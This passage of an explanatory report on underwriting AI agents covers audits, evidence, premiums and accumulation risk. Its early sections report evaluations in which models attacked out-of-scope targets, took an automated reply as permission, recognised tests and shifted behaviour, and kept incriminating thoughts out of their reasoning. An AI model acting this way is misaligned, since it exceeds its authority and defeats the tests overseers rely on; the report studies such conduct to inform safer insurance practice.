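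These percentages are not accident rates, because the researchers designed the scenarios to bring out this behaviour and switched off OpenAI's cyber filters, which would probably have blocked much of it. The scenarios included the ten in which Astra had misbehaved most often in early testing, but these inflated the overall figure only slightly. Astra attacked in 26 of the 50 runs of those ten scenarios, and if those runs are part of the total, its rate in the other 90 scenarios was still about 27 per cent. Some runs ended before the model could finish, so longer runs might have produced higher rates.

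OpenAI reached a different conclusion about the same two models. It reported that Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Both results can be true, because Astra may behave better in everyday work but worse when it is stuck on a hard problem and has an unauthorised way around it. An insurer that saw only average behaviour would charge less for Astra, even though its worst behaviour is more dangerous.

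The evaluation is most useful for comparing precautions. When Souly and colleagues added a sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, Astra's attacks in the ten selected scenarios fell from 26 in 50 runs to four in 49. An insurer could reasonably require such a sentence, since it costs nothing. But Astra still attacked in 8 per cent of these difficult cases, so the sentence is no substitute for cutting off network access.

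Astra also asked for permission in 82 per cent of runs of those scenarios. The only reply was an automatic message telling it to use its best judgement, which it treated as approval in 44 per cent of runs. If a refund agent needs a person's approval for refunds above $100, the payment software should check for that approval, because the agent may act as if it has approval when it does not.

### When a model recognises the test

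All of these inferences assume that a model behaves in a test as it would in use. If the model recognises the test and changes its behaviour, the result can overstate or understate the risk. The model may attack more freely than it would in reality because it thinks its targets are simulated, or behave unusually well because it suspects that its conduct is being tested.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) ran the 100 scenarios on eight models and measured both effects from the models' chains of thought. The last column of the table shows how often a model stated that its tool results, such as web pages, were fabricated.

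| Model | Attempted to deliver harmful code | Stated that tool results were fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |

GPT-6 Astra was usually right that its surroundings were fake, which may explain some of its attacks, though AISI cannot tell how many. Astra sometimes attacked targets that it had earlier described as probably real, and it claimed to find nonexistent flaws in the simulation. Astra still compares poorly with Sol, because the attacks broke its instructions whether or not the targets were real, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

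The low scores are also hard to interpret. Anthropic's newer models attacked much less than Mythos 5, but they were also much more likely to suspect that their conduct was being tested, so Järviniemi and colleagues cannot say how much of the improvement comes from better behaviour. An insurer that gave a discount for Opus 5.5's score of zero might be rewarding the model's ability to spot a test. METR similarly worries that future models showing far fewer undesirable tendencies may have learned to evade detection.

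The rule of three can also give a much weaker bound when a model recognises that it is being tested. If the refund agent recognised 89 per cent of its 6,000 tests, and its behaviour in those tests gave no evidence about its behaviour in use, only 660 tests would count. The upper bound would rise from 1,000 severe leaks a year to about 9,100. This calculation still assumes that the 660 tests are typical. The model may also recognise tests without writing this down. OpenAI reports that Astra controls its chain of thought better than Sol does and is less likely to put incriminating information in it.

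Testers can make their simulations more realistic, as AISI did for Astra by giving the simulator extra tools and letting it correct its mistakes. In most runs, Astra still called its tool results fabricated. Replaying real conversations, as OpenAI does before a release, removes many of the clues that a model is being tested, but it works better for chat than for an agent that needs a working environment.

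Another remedy is to vary the clues about whether a situation is real and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Järviniemi and colleagues took Mythos 5's record of the July incident and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the intended victim was a real person. This made the model more likely to say, when asked directly, that an attack would cause harm, but it still attacked in every run they observed when they let it continue the task. Even after they added a section telling it not to attack, it did so in three of 25 runs. For an underwriter, a model's answers about how it would act are therefore very weak evidence of its actual behaviour.

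The insurer can also collect evidence from real use, where there is no test for the model to recognise. Severe leaks are too rare to count, but attempts blocked by a design limit may be common enough. Suppose the refund agent asks for other customers' records 20 times a year and the database refuses each time. Suppose also that 3,000 tests of the restriction without a failure show that it fails at most once in 1,000 attempts. Leaks by this route should then happen no more than about once in 50 years. This estimate depends on the agent continuing to make about 20 attempts a year, so the company has to log every refusal and tell the insurer if the number rises.

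## Checking whether the evidence can be trusted

An underwriter usually sees test results secondhand, in a report the applicant chose to send. Suppose the company that sells the refund agent reports three costly errors in 6,000 tests. The statistics may be sound, but the underwriter still has to check whether the tests were run as described and whether they apply to the product on sale.

### Questions to ask about a test report

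The underwriter should first check who ran the tests. A company's own staff know the product best, but they have a reason to grade it kindly. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan for outside audits of the companies that build the most capable models. The lead author works at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), and two of the many co-authors work for AIUC. Under the plan, a company's internal audit department does not count as independent, and lead auditors should not directly own shares in the company they audit, although many experts on frontier AI own such shares.

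The next check is who paid for the audit. An auditor's fee should not depend on the result, but even an auditor on a fixed fee will hope for more work from the client. In other fields, a client typically threatens an auditor's independence once it provides 10 or 15 per cent of the auditor's annual fees. A tester that earns $500,000 of its $2 million income from one AI company gets 25 per cent from that client, well above this threshold. Brundage and colleagues think AI may need a higher threshold because there are so few frontier developers to audit.

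A company can also get a flattering result from honest testers by hiring several and submitting only the best report. If the refund agent's true error rate is 0.05 per cent, a set of 6,000 tests has about a 20 per cent chance of producing one error or none. If three testers each run 6,000 tests, the chance that at least one finds so few errors is about 49 per cent. The underwriter should therefore ask for a list of every test the company commissioned, including any it stopped early.

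The tester's access determines which claims the tests can support. With *black-box* access, a tester can only send questions and read the answers. *Grey-box* access adds some internal information, such as logs, and *white-box* access includes everything, even the model's weights. Black-box access is enough to count the refund agent's false promises. To confirm that the payment software rejects refunds above $100, the tester needs to see the settings and try to break the limit directly. To learn whether staff repaired known faults, the tester needs the incident log and interviews. Access to a model's reasoning may also show whether it recognised that it was being tested.

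*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) also argues that auditors need enough data and computing power to test thoroughly. If a company let a tester run only 100 conversations a day, 6,000 tests would take two months. Brundage and colleagues want developers to promise not to view, keep or train on an auditor's questions without permission, because otherwise next year's score may only reflect training on those questions.

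The underwriter then has to compare the tested product with the insured one. Brundage and colleagues use the term *abstraction error* for a wrong conclusion that comes from treating one part of a company as if it represented the whole. An auditor might test the refund agent that most shops use and miss a version with higher refund limits that the company built for one large customer. The auditor might also test two agents separately and find both safe because only one can read customer records and only the other can send messages outside the shop. If the shop connects them, they can leak the records together.

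A good report also lists what the auditor left out and why. Lack of time is a common and fairly innocent reason. It is more serious if the company refused access, and Brundage and colleagues think auditors should then draw an adverse conclusion, as financial auditors do, unless the company can justify the refusal. If the company sends only a summary of the report, the underwriter can ask the auditor to confirm in writing that the summary is fair.

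Finally, someone else should be able to repeat the work. They would need the questions, the grading rules and the pass marks, preferably with proof that the testers fixed them before seeing any results. The insurer can run a spot check instead of repeating everything. If the refund agent's true error rate were ten times the reported one, 600 new tests would produce three errors on average, compared with 0.3 if the report were right. A check of this size would usually expose an understatement that large, but it could not show that the true rate was double the reported one. Regrading the saved conversations is cheaper and would show whether the original graders were too lenient.

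### Levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves. Below these levels, the table adds the signed questionnaire, which is still a common basis for insurance. The researchers describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Length and rough cost | Basis for the conclusions | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
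| Signed questionnaire | Hours | The applicant's answers | Anything the signer misstates or does not know |
| AAL-1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Black-box tests, some internal documents and the company's own statements | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months; $1 million or more | Direct evidence from logs, interviews, past incidents and repeats of the company's own tests | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample, sophisticated fraud |
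| AAL-3 (high) | Several years; perhaps several million dollars a year | White-box access, continuous monitoring and the right to examine anything | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous; perhaps several million dollars a year | Checks on the computer hardware, surprise inspections and several separate audit teams | Entirely new methods of evasion |

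In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They did not think AAL-3 or AAL-4 was feasible yet.

The levels describe the auditor's confidence, not the product's safety. An auditor could be highly confident that a company's safeguards are poor, so an insurer should not give a discount just because an audit reached AAL-2.

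The most important difference for an underwriter is between AAL-1 and AAL-2. At AAL-1 the auditor mostly relies on what the company says, while at AAL-2 the auditor checks it and can catch a company that ignores its own policies or reports only its best results. Neither level reliably catches fraud, so the insurer still needs the company to sign its statements, and needs a remedy if they are false.

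These audits cost far too much for most companies that sell AI agents. An insurer might justify a $1 million audit for a frontier developer that wants a coverage limit of several hundred million dollars, but not for a refund agent with a $5 million policy. Insurers can still apply the same distinction on a smaller scale. For the refund agent, an outsider could spend a week rerunning some of the tests, reading the payment log and watching staff approve refunds.

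Even that would be a large improvement on a questionnaire. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of Lloyd's underwriters thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. In another survey, only one business in five said it had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. "Adequate" is a lower bar than "mature", and the surveys asked different people, so the comparison is only weak evidence that underwriters are too trusting.

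### AIUC's conflict of interest

AIUC writes the AIUC-1 standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. The security researcher Zack Korman has argued that this creates a conflict of interest at every step. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Lenny Zeltser compares AIUC with the credit rating agencies, which took payment from the companies whose debt they rated. That arrangement contributed to the inflated ratings that preceded the 2008 financial crisis.

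The outside auditor only partly solves this problem. Schellman describes itself as an independent assessor with no conflicts of interest, but the vendor chooses its auditor and can hire a different one next year. An underwriter who wants an error rate has to rely on AIUC's own tests, even if the auditor is independent. AIUC also helps companies fix their faults before it tests them. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to keep such consulting strictly separate from their audits.

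AIUC's founders reply that, unlike a rating agency, they would suffer if certified agents caused losses. Co-founder Rajiv Dattani argued in *Underwriting Superintelligence*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast, that insurers have no interest in lax requirements because "they're the ones paying". The podcast's host had invested in AIUC. How convincing this argument is depends on how much AIUC itself would pay.

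As a managing general agent, AIUC seems to pay no claims directly. A licensed insurer issues the policies and is liable for claims, according to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026), which cites unnamed media reports. Mindgard, which sells AI security tests, names Beazley as one such insurer. Joerg Proeve also writes in Insurance Thought Leadership that the cover is on "Beazley paper", meaning that Beazley issues the policies. Such arrangements normally work this way. A Lloyd's model agreement for a similar kind of agent authorises the agent to sell insurance "for the Underwriters' account".

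According to Mindgard, AIUC earns a commission on premiums and may earn a further commission if claims are low. Neither Mindgard nor Proeve gives the percentages, so the figures in this example are invented. Suppose AIUC sells $10 million of policies a year and keeps 20 per cent of the premiums, or $2 million. It also gets a fifth of any profit left after claims and the insurer's other expenses of $1 million.

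| | Good year | Bad year |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | $4 million | $9 million |
| Profit or loss before sharing | $3 million profit | $2 million loss |
| AIUC's total commission | $2.6 million | $2 million |
| Insurer's result | $2.4 million profit | $2 million loss |

Claims are $5 million higher in the bad year, of which AIUC bears $600,000 (12 per cent) and its partner $4.4 million. If claims rose further, AIUC would bear none of the extra cost that year. It could also make up the $600,000 by certifying more companies, since another $3 million of premiums would earn it that much in basic commission.

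AIUC therefore has an incentive to certify carefully, but probably a much weaker one than an insurer that pays its own claims. When a company buys the certificate without the insurance, AIUC has no commission that depends on claims. AIUC would lose more if a partner ended the arrangement after heavy losses, which might happen, although claims can take years to arrive. Beazley has a much stronger reason to check AIUC's work, and evidence that it does so would answer the critics better than AIUC's share of the losses does.

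The founders' argument better supports having insurers choose and pay the auditors. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance, so that insurers risk their own capital on the assessment. Brundage and colleagues also think payment by insurers deserves attention, because insurers profit from accurate assessments. They admit there is little evidence about how well the alternatives to payment by developers work, and they do not recommend one.

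### Why developers avoid creating evidence

Because test records can prove that a developer knew about a fault, it may prefer not to run the test. Suppose an agent has a hidden flaw with a 10 per cent chance a year of causing a $2 million loss. If the company has never looked for the flaw, victims might have a 40 per cent chance of proving negligence, so its expected liability is $80,000 a year. If a test found the flaw and the company ignored it, their chance might be 90 per cent, for an expected liability of $180,000. (These figures are invented, and they ignore insurance.)

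If the repair costs $150,000, a company that has found the flaw will pay for it, because leaving the flaw alone would cost more. But the company would have been $70,000 better off that year without the test. Skipping the test would have hurt the public, since the repair prevents $200,000 of expected harm. If the repair costs only $50,000, the company gains from testing, so companies are most tempted to avoid tests when repairs are likely to be expensive.

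A duty-of-care standard can remove this temptation by requiring the test. If courts treated failure to run the test as carelessness, victims might have a 90 per cent chance of winning whether or not the company knew about the flaw. Finding and repairing the flaw for $150,000 would then be cheaper than the expected liability of $180,000.

US federal courts generally don't let a victim use repairs made after an injury as evidence of negligence, which gives developers some help. But the rule doesn't cover a test report from before the injury, which is the kind of evidence an underwriter needs.

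Developers also worry about sharing internal data with their own insurers. Proeve writes that policyholders resist doing so because an insurer might use the data against them in a dispute over cover. Insurers, in turn, have a reason not to look for weaknesses. Proeve learned at a cyber insurance agency that a client could sue the agency if it scanned the client's network, found a weakness and did nothing.

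### Four remedies

*Legal privilege* keeps certain communications between a client and its lawyer out of court, so a developer might ask its lawyers to commission the tests. This protection is unreliable, because privilege covers legal advice rather than the underlying facts, and courts look at why the company wanted the report. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security firm's report on a data breach, even though the bank's lawyers had arranged it, partly because the bank would have needed a similar report anyway. Routine safety tests would be even harder to protect. Privilege also suits underwriting poorly, because a developer may lose the protection if it shows the report to its insurer, but can't use the report to get a lower premium or to defend itself if it keeps it secret.

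Proeve prefers an *independent intermediary*, which would collect technical evidence from developers and turn it into data insurers can use. The refund agent's maker could give the intermediary its full logs, and the insurer would receive only an error rate and a list of unrepaired faults. This would ease the distrust between policyholder and insurer, but a court could still order the intermediary to produce its files. Proeve compares the intermediary to a credit rating agency between borrower and lender. But critics also use rating agencies as their example of what is wrong with AIUC, and the intermediary would face the same pressure if developers chose and paid it.

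*Protected reporting* would let companies report faults without identifying themselves. Trout and colleagues want NIST to run a voluntary, anonymised database, modelled on NASA's aviation database. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional breach can usually avoid a penalty from the regulator. A similar database for AI would help insurers learn which faults are common. It would not help them price a particular company's policy, because they could not tell which reports came from that company.

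Under *compulsory disclosure*, a careful company no longer suffers for being more open than its competitors. Trout and colleagues recommend it for severe incidents, modelled on US rules that require listed companies to disclose serious cyberattacks. Those disclosures would come only after something had gone badly wrong, so they would reveal few of the ordinary faults that tests find. A company might also avoid investigating an incident closely in case it proved severe enough to report.

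The most practical arrangement for an underwriter would be a contract in which the company agrees to a test plan in advance and lets an independent tester send every result directly to the insurer. In return, the insurer would promise not to refuse a claim because of a fault that the company had disclosed and repaired on time. A victim's lawyer could still obtain the results, but they would include proof of the repairs.

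### When a false statement voids the policy

*Travelers v. International Control Services* (2022) shows the risk of an insurer relying on a signed statement. International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer, applied to Travelers for cyber insurance and stated that it used multi-factor authentication to control access to its systems. Soon after the policy began, ransomware attackers broke into one of its servers. Travelers investigated and alleged that the company used multi-factor authentication only on its firewall, not on the server.

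Travelers asked a federal court in Illinois for *rescission*, which cancels a policy as if it had never existed. Rescission is harsher than an exclusion because the policyholder also loses cover for claims unrelated to the false statement. The policyholder agreed to rescission within two months, so the court never decided whether the allegations were true. In Illinois, a false statement can void a policy if it materially affected the insurer's decision to accept the risk, even if the applicant did not mean to deceive. Other places have different rules.

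The same mistake may have been common. Proeve recalls that many applicants for cyber insurance answered "yes" to the question about multi-factor authentication, and that "half the time" they had not set it up properly. This is one insurance adviser's impression, not a measurement. It is plausible, though, because the person who signs may know that the company bought the software without knowing which servers it protects.

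Questions about AI are even easier to answer wrongly. Mondaq's *When AI Goes Off-Script* advises insurers to ask whether a named person is accountable for each autonomous system and how the company finds AI tools that employees use without permission. A manager can check the first answer against a list of names, but nobody can be sure of having found every unauthorised tool.

Suppose the refund agent's maker writes that "a human reviews all refunds above $100", but the software approves them automatically when nobody is on duty at night. If a large fraudulent refund goes through at 3 a.m., the insurer may argue that it would never have sold the policy on those terms had it known this. The statement "we test every version before release" could cause the same problem if the model's supplier changes the model without telling the company.

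In Help Net Security's *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?*, David Halbreich, a lawyer who represents policyholders, recommends that an insurance policy penalise only important statements that the company knew were false. It should also rule out rescission of the whole policy and limit any loss of cover to the people responsible for the statement. He suggests that risk managers start questioning product teams several months before renewal, including about products planned for the coming year. They should also be wary of what they sign, since it is easier to confirm that a company has a policy on AI use than that everyone follows it.

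This advice protects the policyholder, but an insurer that accepted all of it would have little remedy against careless answers. A more specific statement would serve both companies better. The refund agent's maker could write that "since 1 March, the payment software has blocked refunds above $100 between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m. unless an employee approves them; outside those hours it approves them automatically". The insurer would learn about the gap before setting the price, and could ask the maker to close it. The maker could prove its statement from its settings and payment log.

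### A checklist for underwriters

Insurers that specialise in AI ask for test procedures, performance monitoring, audit trails, plans for escalating problems and controls on suppliers, according to Mondaq's *Insuring AI*. A company can provide documents on all of these without giving the insurer a reason to change its price. *Insurance-grade evidence* here means safety evidence that is specific, representative, checked and current enough to change an insurer's price or terms, though the term is not an established one.

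Some weaknesses in the evidence matter more than others. A test by the company's own staff can still affect the premium if an outsider reruns part of it and gets similar results. But if the test was run on a different product from the one being insured, it can't affect the premium, however well it was done.

| Question | Can change the price | Only supports the application |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran the test? | Outsiders with no stake in the result, or staff whose work outsiders have checked | The company's staff, with no outside check |
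| Who paid? | A fixed fee from the insurer, or from a company that disclosed every test it commissioned | One favourable report that the company selected |
| What could the tester see? | Enough to check the claim, such as settings and logs for a spending limit | A demonstration or a completed questionnaire |
| What did the tester examine? | The product on sale, with its current model, instructions, tools and limits | A benchmark score for the underlying model |
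| What did the tester leave out? | A full list of omissions, with reasons | A certificate or summary with no stated scope |
| Can someone repeat it? | Saved conversations, grading rules and pass marks set in advance | A score with no method |
| Do people supervise the system? | Logs of approvals and refusals, and results from planted errors | A written policy that requires human review |
| What faults does the company know about? | A dated list with repairs and retests | A statement that there are no known faults |
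| What did the company sign? | Specific, dated statements that the signer checked against records | "We test all our AI systems" |

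## Setting the premium and terms

Once an insurer trusts the evidence about a system, it still has to turn that evidence into a price. Trout and colleagues propose a formula, which they call schematic:

Premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system features × sector × accumulation loading) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

### The terms of the formula

Severity, probability and exposure together give the expected loss. *Severity* is the cost of a claim. Public databases of AI incidents rarely record costs, so Trout and colleagues suggest using figures from similar losses that did not involve AI. For example, a chatbot that copies a protected text exposes a company to much the same damages as an employee who does the same. Red teaming can indicate the cost of the worst cases. *Probability* is the chance of a loss per unit of use, estimated from a performance evaluation. *Exposure* is the amount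 of use, such as the number of conversations. If the insurer bases the premium on revenue instead of use, companies that use their agents lightly subsidise those that use them heavily.

The other factors raise or lower the expected loss. For *system features*, Trout and colleagues point to property insurance in wildfire-prone areas, where underwriters look at the slope of the land, the wind, the brush near the house and the building materials. With an AI agent, they might look at whether it acts or only recommends, and how it resists prompt injection. Some defences separate the agent's instructions from the material it reads, which guarantees protection against certain attacks. Others detect attacks but sometimes miss them, so they deserve a smaller discount.

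The *sector* factor reflects that the same agent can do more damage in some businesses than in others. A regulator may step in after a mistake in financial services, but probably not after one in a shop's stock records. The *accumulation loading* is a charge for the chance that one cause produces claims from many policyholders at once. Trout and colleagues consider this charge the most uncertain part of the price.

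Dividing expected claims by one minus the margin makes the margin a share of the premium. An insurer that expects $80,000 of claims and wants to keep 20 per cent of the premium must charge $100,000. Adding 20 per cent to $80,000 would produce a premium of only $96,000.

### The refund agent's premium

The refund agent handles 2 million conversations a year and makes an estimated 1,000 costly errors. (All the figures for the agent are still invented.) Suppose one error in ten leads to a claim, and the average claim costs the insurer $2,000. The insurer should expect 100 claims a year, costing $200,000. It also assumes a 1 per cent chance a year of a data leak costing $3 million, which adds $30,000. The formula takes only one probability and one severity, so the insurer has to calculate each kind of loss separately and add the results, which gives a total of $230,000.

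The insurer applies a factor of 0.85 for good safeguards, 1.2 for the sector and 1.3 for accumulation. Their product is 1.326, which raises the $230,000 to about $305,000. The insurer needs 35 per cent of the premium for expenses and profit, so it divides by 0.65 and charges about $469,000.

In a year without a shared failure, the insurer would expect to pay about $235,000 in claims. That is half the premium, which is in the middle of insurers' usual target range.

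The premium depends heavily on inputs that the tests do not measure. If one error in 20 led to a claim instead of one in ten, the premium would fall to about $265,000. If the chance of a leak were 3 per cent instead of 1 per cent, it would rise to about $592,000.

### How better evidence lowers the price

The estimate of 1,000 errors comes from three errors in 6,000 tests, and the true number could plausibly be as high as 2,920. If the company instead ran 24,000 tests and found 12 errors, the measured rate would be the same, but the plausible range would be narrower.

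| Test result | Errors a year | Expected loss before factors | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 errors in 6,000 tests, measured rate | 1,000 | $230,000 | $469,000 |
| 3 errors in 6,000 tests, top of the interval | 2,920 | $614,000 | $1,253,000 |
| 12 errors in 24,000 tests, measured rate | 1,000 | $230,000 | $469,000 |
| 12 errors in 24,000 tests, top of the interval | 1,746 | $379,000 | $774,000 |

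An insurer that charged $469,000 after the smaller test could lose a lot of money if the true rate were near the top of the interval. It probably couldn't charge $1,253,000, because a competitor would take the business. If it charged the midpoint, the premium would be about $861,000 after 6,000 tests and $621,000 after 24,000. The larger test would save the company about $240,000 a year, even though the agent would be no safer. The 18,000 extra tests would cost $1,800 at 10 cents a conversation, plus the time people spend checking the answers.

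More tests can also raise the premium. If the company found 24 errors in 24,000 tests, the premium at the measured rate would be about $877,000. A company that expects good results therefore has more reason to pay for extra tests than one that expects bad results. Its willingness to pay is mildly reassuring, but the insurer still needs to see every result, and extra tests will not help if the questions are unrepresentative.

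### What the formula leaves out

The formula deducts only a profit margin, but an insurer also has to pay commissions, taxes, claims staff and underwriting costs, so the example uses 35 per cent for expenses and profit together. Some of these expenses do not grow with the premium. A $15,000 technical review would take about 3 per cent of the refund agent's premium but 75 per cent of a $20,000 premium. An insurer may therefore give a small company a short questionnaire and a crude price, however good the company's evidence is.

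The cost of capital is harder to include because the right charge depends on the insurer's other policies, which the formula reflects only through the accumulation loading. If the refund agent were the insurer's only customer, the insurer would need nearly $3 million in reserve for a leak. At a 10 per cent annual return for investors, this would cost nearly $300,000 a year, ten times the leak's expected cost. If the insurer had 100 such customers whose leaks were independent, it would expect one leak a year, and $9 million would cover the claims in about 98 years out of 100. The $6 million above the expected claims would cost $600,000 a year, or $6,000 per customer.

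The factor for system features can also count the same safeguard twice. If the agent's answer filter was running during the tests, the measured error rate already includes its benefit. The 0.85 factor should cover only what the tests did not measure, such as how quickly staff can switch the agent off. Without that factor the premium would be $552,000, so applying it wrongly could cost the insurer $83,000 a year.

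### Deductibles, limits and conditions

The insurer can change the terms as well as the price. With a deductible of $500 per claim, the insurer would pay $1,500 on each of the 100 expected claims, and the premium would fall by $102,000 to about $367,000. The company would expect to pay $50,000 in deductibles, so it would save about $52,000 in an average year. It would also have more reason to prevent errors.

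With a deductible of $2,000, the insurer would pay nothing for a typical error and would charge about $61,000 to cover the leak. A company that can afford $200,000 a year in small claims might prefer this, since insuring those claims costs $408,000. But the premium would depend almost entirely on the chance of a leak, which even 24,000 tests cannot measure. A better estimate of the error rate would no longer lower the premium. A deductible of $300,000 for the whole year would preserve more of the evidence's value. The company would pay for the expected errors itself, and the insurer would take the risk that the tests had badly understated their number.

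A lower limit reduces the premium by leaving the company to pay more of the largest losses. A *sublimit* does this for one kind of loss without reducing the rest of the cover. If the insurer paid at most $1 million for a data leak, its expected cost from leaks would fall from $30,000 to $10,000 and the premium would fall by about $41,000. The company would have to pay the other $2 million itself. That gives it a strong incentive to prevent leaks if it has $2 million, but a much weaker one if it would go bankrupt.

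Discounts let the company decide which safeguards are worth having. The 0.85 factor saves it $83,000 a year, so it has a financial reason to install safeguards that cost $60,000 a year but not ones that cost $100,000, unless those bring other benefits. Trout and colleagues like this flexibility because the strictest controls may suit a bank but be excessive for a lower-risk business.

If the insurer considers a safeguard essential, it can make the safeguard a condition of cover. For example, the policy might require the payment software to reject refunds above $100, and allow the insurer to refuse claims for larger refunds paid while that limit was off. A condition this specific is easy to check, whereas a requirement to maintain "adequate safeguards" would likely lead to disputes after a loss about what counts as adequate.

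The insurer can also refuse to sell or renew a policy. Trout and colleagues suggest auditing a company twice, with time for repairs in between, then raising the premium or declining renewal if the faults remain. Losing cover is a much more serious threat to a vendor whose customers insist on insurance than to one whose customers don't ask for it.

### How much insurers reward safety

Trout and colleagues present nuclear and cyber insurance as models for insuring AI. They report that nuclear insurers vary premiums by up to about 40 per cent based on engineers' safety reports, an adjustment Trout calls the Engineering Rating Factor. They cite Gudgel's (2023) history of nuclear insurance, *Insurance and the public–private management of risk at US commercial nuclear power*.

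The 40 per cent is a maximum, and it could mean either the largest discount or the gap between the best and worst plants. If ratings ran from 20 per cent below a standard premium to 20 per cent above it, the best plant would pay a third less than the worst. Nuclear insurers also have the unusual advantage that a plant with a poor rating cannot switch to a more lenient pool. According to the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, American Nuclear Insurers is the only pool that writes nuclear liability insurance.

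The figure of up to 25 per cent for cyber insurance discounts comes partly from *Post-Incident Audits on Cyber Insurance Discounts* (Panda, Woods and colleagues, 2019), which collected 26 pricing schemes that cyber insurers had filed in California. In its main example, an information company with $40 million in revenue would pay $3,630 for $1 million of data breach cover. The underwriter could use their judgement to take up to 25 per cent off for security measures such as a firewall.

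The largest discount would therefore be about $908. Panda and colleagues put the cost of operating a firewall at $2,960 and use an estimate that it cuts losses by 80 per cent. They also use a 1.5 per cent annual chance of a $170,000 breach, which gives an expected loss of $2,550, so the firewall would save the insurer about $2,040. The insurer would pass on less than half of this saving, and the discount would cover less than a third of the firewall's cost. (The $170,000 is a median. A few very large breaches could make the average loss, and so the saving, considerably higher.)

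In *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies*, Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues studied whether insurers can tell their clients' risks apart. According to a summary in Schneier on Security, *Analyzing Cyber Insurance Policies* (2017), many policies used a flat rate, and only the more sophisticated ones took account of security controls. Pricing may have improved since then. Trout and colleagues say that cyber insurers now rely more on automated scans of an applicant's systems.

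A discount also gives companies a reason to lie if nobody checks their answers. Panda and colleagues interviewed nine UK underwriters. Eight used forms that applicants filled in themselves, three used external audits and one used on-site audits. The researchers then modelled an insurer that audits only after a claim and refuses to pay if the company lied to get its discount. An audit is worthwhile if the chance of a lie multiplied by the loss exceeds the cost of the audit. For a $170,000 loss, a $5,000 audit is worthwhile if the chance of a lie is above 3 per cent, but a $100,000 audit is worthwhile only if the chance is above 59 per cent.

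The insurer doesn't have to audit every claim. In the firewall example, a company gains $908 a year by lying but loses $170,000 if it has a breach and the insurer investigates. If the company cares only about its average costs, lying stops being profitable once the insurer audits about 36 per cent of breach claims. Auditing only some claims should work better for the refund agent, because its insurer expects about 100 claims a year and so has many chances to discover a false statement, while a typical cyber policyholder in the model has a breach about once in 67 years.

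Fire insurance offers a more systematic way to reward safety. Verisk's Insurance Services Office runs the US Fire Suppression Rating Schedule, which descends from a schedule published in 1915. It scores each community from 0 to 105.5 on its emergency communications, fire department and water supply. Property insurers use the scores in setting prices, and better-rated communities pay less. Because the scores come from published criteria, an underwriter has less room to give one customer a better deal on instinct.

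Trout and colleagues want a similar score for AI agents, covering their safeguards, monitoring, test results and governance. But the fire schedule rates communities, and a single homeowner can do little about the local water supply. An AI score would have to rate individual products, which change much faster than fire departments. There is also only indirect evidence that such schedules reduce losses. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that up-to-date building codes save $11 for every $1 they cost. This supports the codes, but it does not show that insurers' discounts led anyone to adopt them.

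### Why the incentive may be weak

The formula is less objective than it looks, because nobody has measured the factors for AI agents. Using the same test results, one underwriter might give the refund agent 0.75 for safeguards, 1.0 for sector and 1.1 for accumulation, and charge $292,000, while another might choose 0.95, 1.4 and 1.5, and charge $706,000. *The County Fair Cyber Loss Distribution*, which infers cyber losses from the prices of 26 insurers, acknowledges that factors unrelated to losses also affect premiums. A published schedule would make underwriters more consistent, but they could all make the same mistakes until claims showed which features mattered.

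Competition can undermine careful pricing, particularly in a *soft market*, when cover is cheap and plentiful. Suppose a rival offers the refund agent's maker a policy for $350,000 and asks for no tests. After expenses and profit, the rival would have $227,500 for claims, slightly less than the $235,000 the first insurer expects to pay in a year without a shared failure. The rival could sell such policies for years before a shared failure showed that they were underpriced, and by then the first insurer might have lost its customers or dropped its own requirements.

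Researchers also disagree about whether insurers' safety work prevents losses. In a book based on interviews, observation and documents, Talesh argues that cyber insurers' risk management services make companies look responsible without improving their data security. Trout and colleagues are more optimistic. They cite a German survey, published by the insurer Allianz, in which cyber losses at insured companies rose about 70 per cent over four years while losses across the economy rose 250 per cent. However, companies that buy cyber insurance may have been more careful to begin with.

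Even a well-calculated discount may be too small to influence a large AI developer. Suppose a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue pays $5 million for a $50 million policy. A 25 per cent discount would save it $1.25 million, or about an hour's revenue. Delaying a new model for two weeks to finish its safety tests could cost far more than that, so the discount would not change the decision. An $83,000 saving could matter more to the refund agent's maker, since it may cover most of an engineer's salary. Trout therefore favours requiring the largest developers to buy high-limit insurance against catastrophes over a broad requirement to buy low-limit cover for routine losses.

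## Covering losses too large or too widespread for one insurer

The refund agent's insurer multiplied its expected loss by 1.3 to allow for accumulation risk. That factor was a guess, and if an insurer with hundreds of AI policies guesses too low, claims could use up several years of its premiums in a week.

### How one fault reaches many policyholders

Most AI products depend on a few suppliers. Trout and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply the models for about 80 per cent of the market, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google provide about 60 per cent of the cloud computing behind it. A fault at any of these companies could affect thousands of otherwise unrelated businesses.

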